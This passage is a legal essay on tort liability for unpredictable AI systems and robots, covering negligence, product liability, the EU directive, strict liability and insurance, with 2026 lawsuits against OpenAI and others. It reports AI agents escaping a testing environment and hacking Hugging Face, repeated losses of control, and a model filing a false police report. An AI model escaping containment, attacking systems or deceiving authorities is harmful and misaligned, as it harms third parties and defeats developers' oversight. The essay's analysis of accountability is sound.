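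California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also says that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". These claims are consistent, because a type of harm can be foreseeable even when the specific act that causes it is not. OpenAI may have had no idea which agents would attack whom, but it was testing their ability to hack, so unauthorised hacking was about the most obvious thing that could go wrong. California treats the models' unpredictability as a reason to contain and watch them more carefully.

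The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped the testing environment. If the state can prove this, OpenAI would find it very hard to argue that an attack was unforeseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is of limited use for the Hand formula without the total number of tests, because P, the probability of harm, would be much higher if there were 80 failures in a thousand tests than in ten million.

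The precautions are easier to identify. Xinhua reports that OpenAI responded by creating more isolated testing environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to improvements made after an accident, but these measures suggest that Rachum-Twaig was too pessimistic in doubting that there would be any precautions to take.

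In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. In this public response, it did not claim that the attack was unforeseeable. In a negligence case, the point about other labs could hurt OpenAI as much as help it. It might suggest that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but a risk that every competitor has identified is foreseeable, at least from the time they identified it.

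But California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares. The court could therefore decide the whole case without ruling on whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care or breached it. The state wants court orders, civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of profits. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December 2026.

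Four nonprofit groups made a similar choice in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which is directed at Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. They cite reports that AI companies were investigating thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and other losses of control. After so many incidents, no major developer could plausibly call the next break-in an unforeseeable type of harm. Another incident on the groups' list, in which an AI model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, supports Rachum-Twaig's case better, because misleading detectives is not an obvious risk of developing a language model. But a court could still describe the risk more broadly, as a model submitting things to real websites that it should not, and the harm would then look foreseeable.

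Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT may produce a ruling on negligence sooner. The suit, filed on June 1, 2026, includes a common-law negligence claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. If Florida can prove that OpenAI received these warnings, they would be strong evidence that a harm was foreseeable.

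## Product liability and liability without fault

A victim who cannot prove that the designer was careless may still have a claim if the robot was defective. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a business that sells a defective product is liable for any injury or property damage the defect causes. Rachum-Twaig thinks this is the most obvious part of tort law to apply to AI-based robots, since companies make and sell many of them like other goods. But he argues that product liability fails when a robot works as intended and still does harm.

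### The three defects

A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its own specifications. If the home-safety robot's lock jams because a worker fitted the wrong spring, the manufacturer is liable however careful it was, and Rachum-Twaig agrees that AI makes no difference in such a case. But this rule rarely covers what a robot has learned. A software fault is normally the same in every unit, so he treats it as a matter of design. A robot that keeps learning in its owner's home will become different from other units, but it still meets its specification because it was meant to learn.

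A *design defect* is a fault in a product's plan. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This is a cost-benefit test much like the Hand formula. Under the older consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Risk-utility is the preferred test in the current Restatement, but some courts still use the older one.

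A product can also be defective because it lacks *warnings or instructions* that would have reduced its foreseeable risks.

Rachum-Twaig relies on a comment in the Restatement that design and warning defects exist only where the risks are reasonably foreseeable. The same dilemma over foreseeability therefore arises as in negligence whenever a victim claims that the AI itself was the defect. He adds in a footnote that if courts call the risks of AI foreseeable, a manufacturer can reply that customers should have foreseen them too, and perhaps accepted them. He prefers to conclude that some harms fall outside product liability.

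The woman locked in by the home-safety robot can avoid much of this argument because she doesn't have to claim that the robot's ability to learn was the defect. She can argue that it should have had a manual door release, and a court can compare the robot with and without one. Rachum-Twaig nearly concedes this when he suggests that leaving out a shutdown feature could count as a design defect under existing law. So a court can evidently judge the design of an unpredictable machine, though this is much harder when the only safer design is a less capable robot. The Restatement warns against excessive safety, giving the example of cars that cannot go faster than twenty miles per hour. A court might also find it excessive to require a robot to phone its owner before doing anything.

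His argument is weaker still under the consumer-expectations test, which depends on what consumers expect, not on what the manufacturer could foresee. The older Restatement holds sellers liable even if they took all possible care. A family that buys a robot to keep burglars out does not expect it to trap a family member, whether or not the designer foresaw this. Cecil Abungu likewise notes that foreseeability works differently in product liability than in negligence. The manufacturer could argue, as in the footnote, that anyone who buys an autonomous machine should expect surprises. But a buyer can expect surprises without expecting this one, and the victim may not be the buyer.

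A failure-to-warn claim is less promising. The designer could not have warned of a tactic nobody had imagined, though he could have warned that the robot might mistake a resident for a burglar and advised the household to keep another way out. That warning would have helped only if somebody had read and followed it.

The victim may not have to explain why the robot classified her as a burglar. The Restatement lets a court infer a defect from circumstantial evidence if the product failed in a way that ordinarily results from a defect. Rachum-Twaig mentions this rule in a footnote but does not apply it to opaque robots, where it might be most useful. The manufacturer would presumably answer that the robot did not malfunction, because it did what it had learned to do.

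### Services, and harm without injury

Rachum-Twaig also points out that companies increasingly supply robots as a service, and product liability may not apply if nobody sells a product. He imagines a spa that uses robotic masseuses, and an online AI disc jockey that connects to the customer's sound system. Neither the spa's clients nor the disc jockey's customers buy a robot. They can still sue the service provider, but normally have to prove negligence.

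The disc jockey is a better example than the spa, because the spa presumably bought its robots and an injured client could bring a product claim against the manufacturer. The gap is widest for purely digital robots that stay on the provider's own computers, as most chatbots and AI agents do.

The other gap is that product liability generally covers only injury and property damage. A personal assistant that reveals its user's medical history may cause neither. Rachum-Twaig also worries about purely financial losses, which tort law is generally reluctant to compensate, and about lost autonomy, under which he mentions discrimination by robots that nobody designed to discriminate. If the home-safety robot locks the woman in the house for a miserable afternoon but doesn't injure her, she has no product liability claim. False imprisonment requires intent to confine someone, and perhaps nobody had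 that intent if the robot learned the tactic by itself.

This gap is real, but it has little to do with unpredictability. A program with hand-written rules that leaked the same medical history would raise the same problem. Rachum-Twaig can fairly reply that AI will make such harms more common. But product liability is not the only remedy. For example, Jake Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss because Air Canada had been careless.

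### Chatbots in American courts

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of whether product liability applies to AI software. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been using Character A.I., an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the product claims, arguing that the app was a service.

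In May 2025 the court let those claims proceed. It noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. It drew on an earlier Florida case in which a plaintiff blamed a crash on the distracting design of the Lyft driver's app. The court held that Character A.I. was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions" within it. Garcia had complained about what the chatbots said to her son, but she also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave the characters human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent content. The court also let her pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, so a company that supplies technology for another company's app may face a product claim too.

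The ruling suggests a way to avoid the foreseeability problem. Garcia did not have to show that anyone could have predicted a particular message, because people had chosen the features she complained about. The home-safety robot should be an easier case in one respect, because bolting a door is not an idea or an expression.

But the court was only deciding whether the case could continue, so it assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. In July 2025 it refused to certify an appeal, according to the National Law Review. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The case therefore produced no verdict on whether the app was defective and no appeal ruling on whether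 it was a product.

Other courts may have to answer both questions. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated several suits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), though the name is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) considers it unclear whether courts will extend strict product liability to language models, because courts have typically viewed software as a service. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT cannot be a product.

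The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI pleads both design defect and failure to warn. Under the consumer-expectations test, the state argues that ordinary users would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. This argument does not require anyone at OpenAI to have foreseen a particular conversation. The risk-utility claim looks weaker. One of the state's alternative designs is ChatGPT without its "harm-causing features", which describes the result the state wants but not how an engineer would achieve it. The state also proposes more safety testing, which is more concrete but is a way of developing a product rather than a design for one. Rachum-Twaig predicted this sort of difficulty.

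In its complaint, the state says in one place that chatbots provide "an online service" and in another that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI will probably quote the first statement. A court might also ask whether the state, suing on behalf of the public, can bring an injured consumer's claim.

A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked a judge to temporarily halt OpenAI's development of new models until the company adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Neither the ruling nor the request settles whether ChatGPT is a product.

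### The European directive

The European Union has legislated on whether software is a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and, according to a summary by the European Parliament, extends the definition of a product to software. A chart by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, lists software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers. The online disc jockey would therefore count as a product under the directive.

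The directive also requires courts to consider the effect of any ability to go on learning after sale when they decide whether a product is defective. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is almost the opposite of Rachum-Twaig's conclusion about American law. Unforeseeability can still defeat a claim, because manufacturers have a defence if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not yet allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence.

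The directive covers only some types of harm, including death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and property damage. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the original proposal added the loss or corruption of data not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the final text keeps a similar provision. But a robot can leak data without destroying or corrupting it. According to the recitals, privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under the directive, so someone whose personal assistant leaked private information would have to use some other law, as would the woman who was locked in but not hurt.

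The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to adopt the directive into national law, so as of early December 2026 no court had applied it to a robot.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Rachum-Twaig finds it appealing to treat the use of a robot with unknown risks like blasting with explosives, with liability that requires no fault or defect, but thinks this does not fit the doctrine. The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether to impose such liability, and a single factor is not necessarily enough.

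Two of the factors are a high degree of risk and the likelihood that any harm will be great. Rachum-Twaig expects AI-based products to cause harm less often than products operated by humans, and the harm to be no worse. A third factor is that the activity is uncommon, but AI will soon be common, if it is not already. A fourth is that the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community, but he thinks AI's value may far exceed the harm it does. He accepts that a fifth factor, a risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate, applies to nearly all fully AI-based robots. The last factor, that the activity is unsuited to its location, might apply to a medical robot that treats a patient without human supervision.

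Rachum-Twaig is probably right that ordinary robots would fail this test. But it is odd that he predicts less harm when he thinks nobody can estimate its probability. He could sensibly reply that average risks are easier to estimate than new kinds of disaster, but courts could then use those averages in negligence cases too.

Testing AI agents' ability to hack is closer to blasting, since few companies do it and the harm can be large. But a plaintiff who argues that better isolation would have prevented an agent's escape is claiming that reasonable care could have eliminated the risk, which makes the case one of ordinary negligence.

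### Who knows the risks?

A legislature could impose strict liability for harm caused by robots regardless of the six factors. Rachum-Twaig judges this option by Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff's test, which puts liability on whoever can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the comparison. Early product liability law made manufacturers liable because they knew more about their products than customers did. But Rachum-Twaig argues that designers, operators and users of AI-based robots will often be equally ignorant, so there is no economic reason to hold one liable rather than another. He allows for exceptions, such as a medical robot whose operator knows more about the procedure than the patient does.

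The premise of equal ignorance looks doubtful in 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, which Fortune published in October, reports that OpenAI disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI could study what its agents had done, while most outsiders had to wait for it to publish. Calabresi and Hirschoff's test requires only a comparison between the parties, so it can be applied even though the 19 cases do not show that OpenAI can predict the next one. A developer that keeps records, runs tests and can change the software is better placed than a stranger whose data an agent steals, even if the theft would surprise them both.

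In discussing remedies, Rachum-Twaig similarly writes that if anyone could understand the risks and how to prevent them, it would be the designers, and that monitoring might put designers or operators in a good enough position to justify strict liability. If so, equal ignorance of the risks is partly a result of not monitoring. But a small company that builds a robot on somebody else's model and sees little of what goes on inside it may still be equally ignorant.

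Rachum-Twaig considers the reply that strict liability would push designers to find out more. He answers that this may be technologically impossible, and that designers who cannot estimate their risks may do too much or too little. But strict liability also lets a robot's price reflect the harm it causes, an advantage he does not discuss. Suppose a careful designer's robots still injure one household in 100,000, at a cost of $1,000,000 each time. The designer pays nothing under negligence, however many robots are sold, but an average of $10 per robot under strict liability. If the designer has guessed the risk badly, claims will eventually correct the estimate, though the first victims will already have been hurt.

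Strict liability also makes it less risky for a company to look for problems with its robots. In a negligence case, a record of past misbehaviour helps to prove that the next incident was foreseeable, so a company has some reason not to keep one. Under strict liability, the company has to pay whether or not it was negligent, so such a record does it less harm.

According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, some US senators from both parties also want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. This would give them more reason to combat attacks by rogue agents, the senators think. Their argument supports liability in general, not necessarily liability without fault.

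### No-fault insurance

The remaining option is to compensate victims through compulsory insurance and restrict their right to sue, as some places do for car accidents. Rachum-Twaig admits that this would avoid the problems of personhood and foreseeability, but he has three objections.

One objection is that people may take less care if they cannot be sued. Rachum-Twaig does not press it, because he doubts that liability can deter people much when robots are unpredictable. The objection would be stronger if designers could do a good deal to prevent harm, as the manual door release suggests they can.

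Rachum-Twaig puts more weight on the objection that all the relevant countries would have to join one scheme. A robot might have an American manufacturer, a British operator and a Japanese user, and he thinks it politically impossible to get them all to adopt it. But he also notes that several American states and Canadian provinces have no-fault car insurance, and cars cross their borders every day. A state could require insurance for any home-safety robot installed there, wherever the manufacturer is. His objection is much stronger for software agents that can do damage in a country where nobody has installed them.

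His third objection is that it is unclear whether the designers, operators or users of robots should pay, and almost impossible to set premiums for unforeseeable harms. Drivers, by contrast, are both the main causes and the main victims of car accidents, so it seems fair that they all pay. A legislature could decide who pays for robots, even if somewhat arbitrarily, and insurers could cap their payouts and adjust premiums as claims come in. This would work tolerably for thousands of household robots that fail one at a time, but badly if one faulty update made all of them lock their doors on the same night, because the insurer would face every claim at once.
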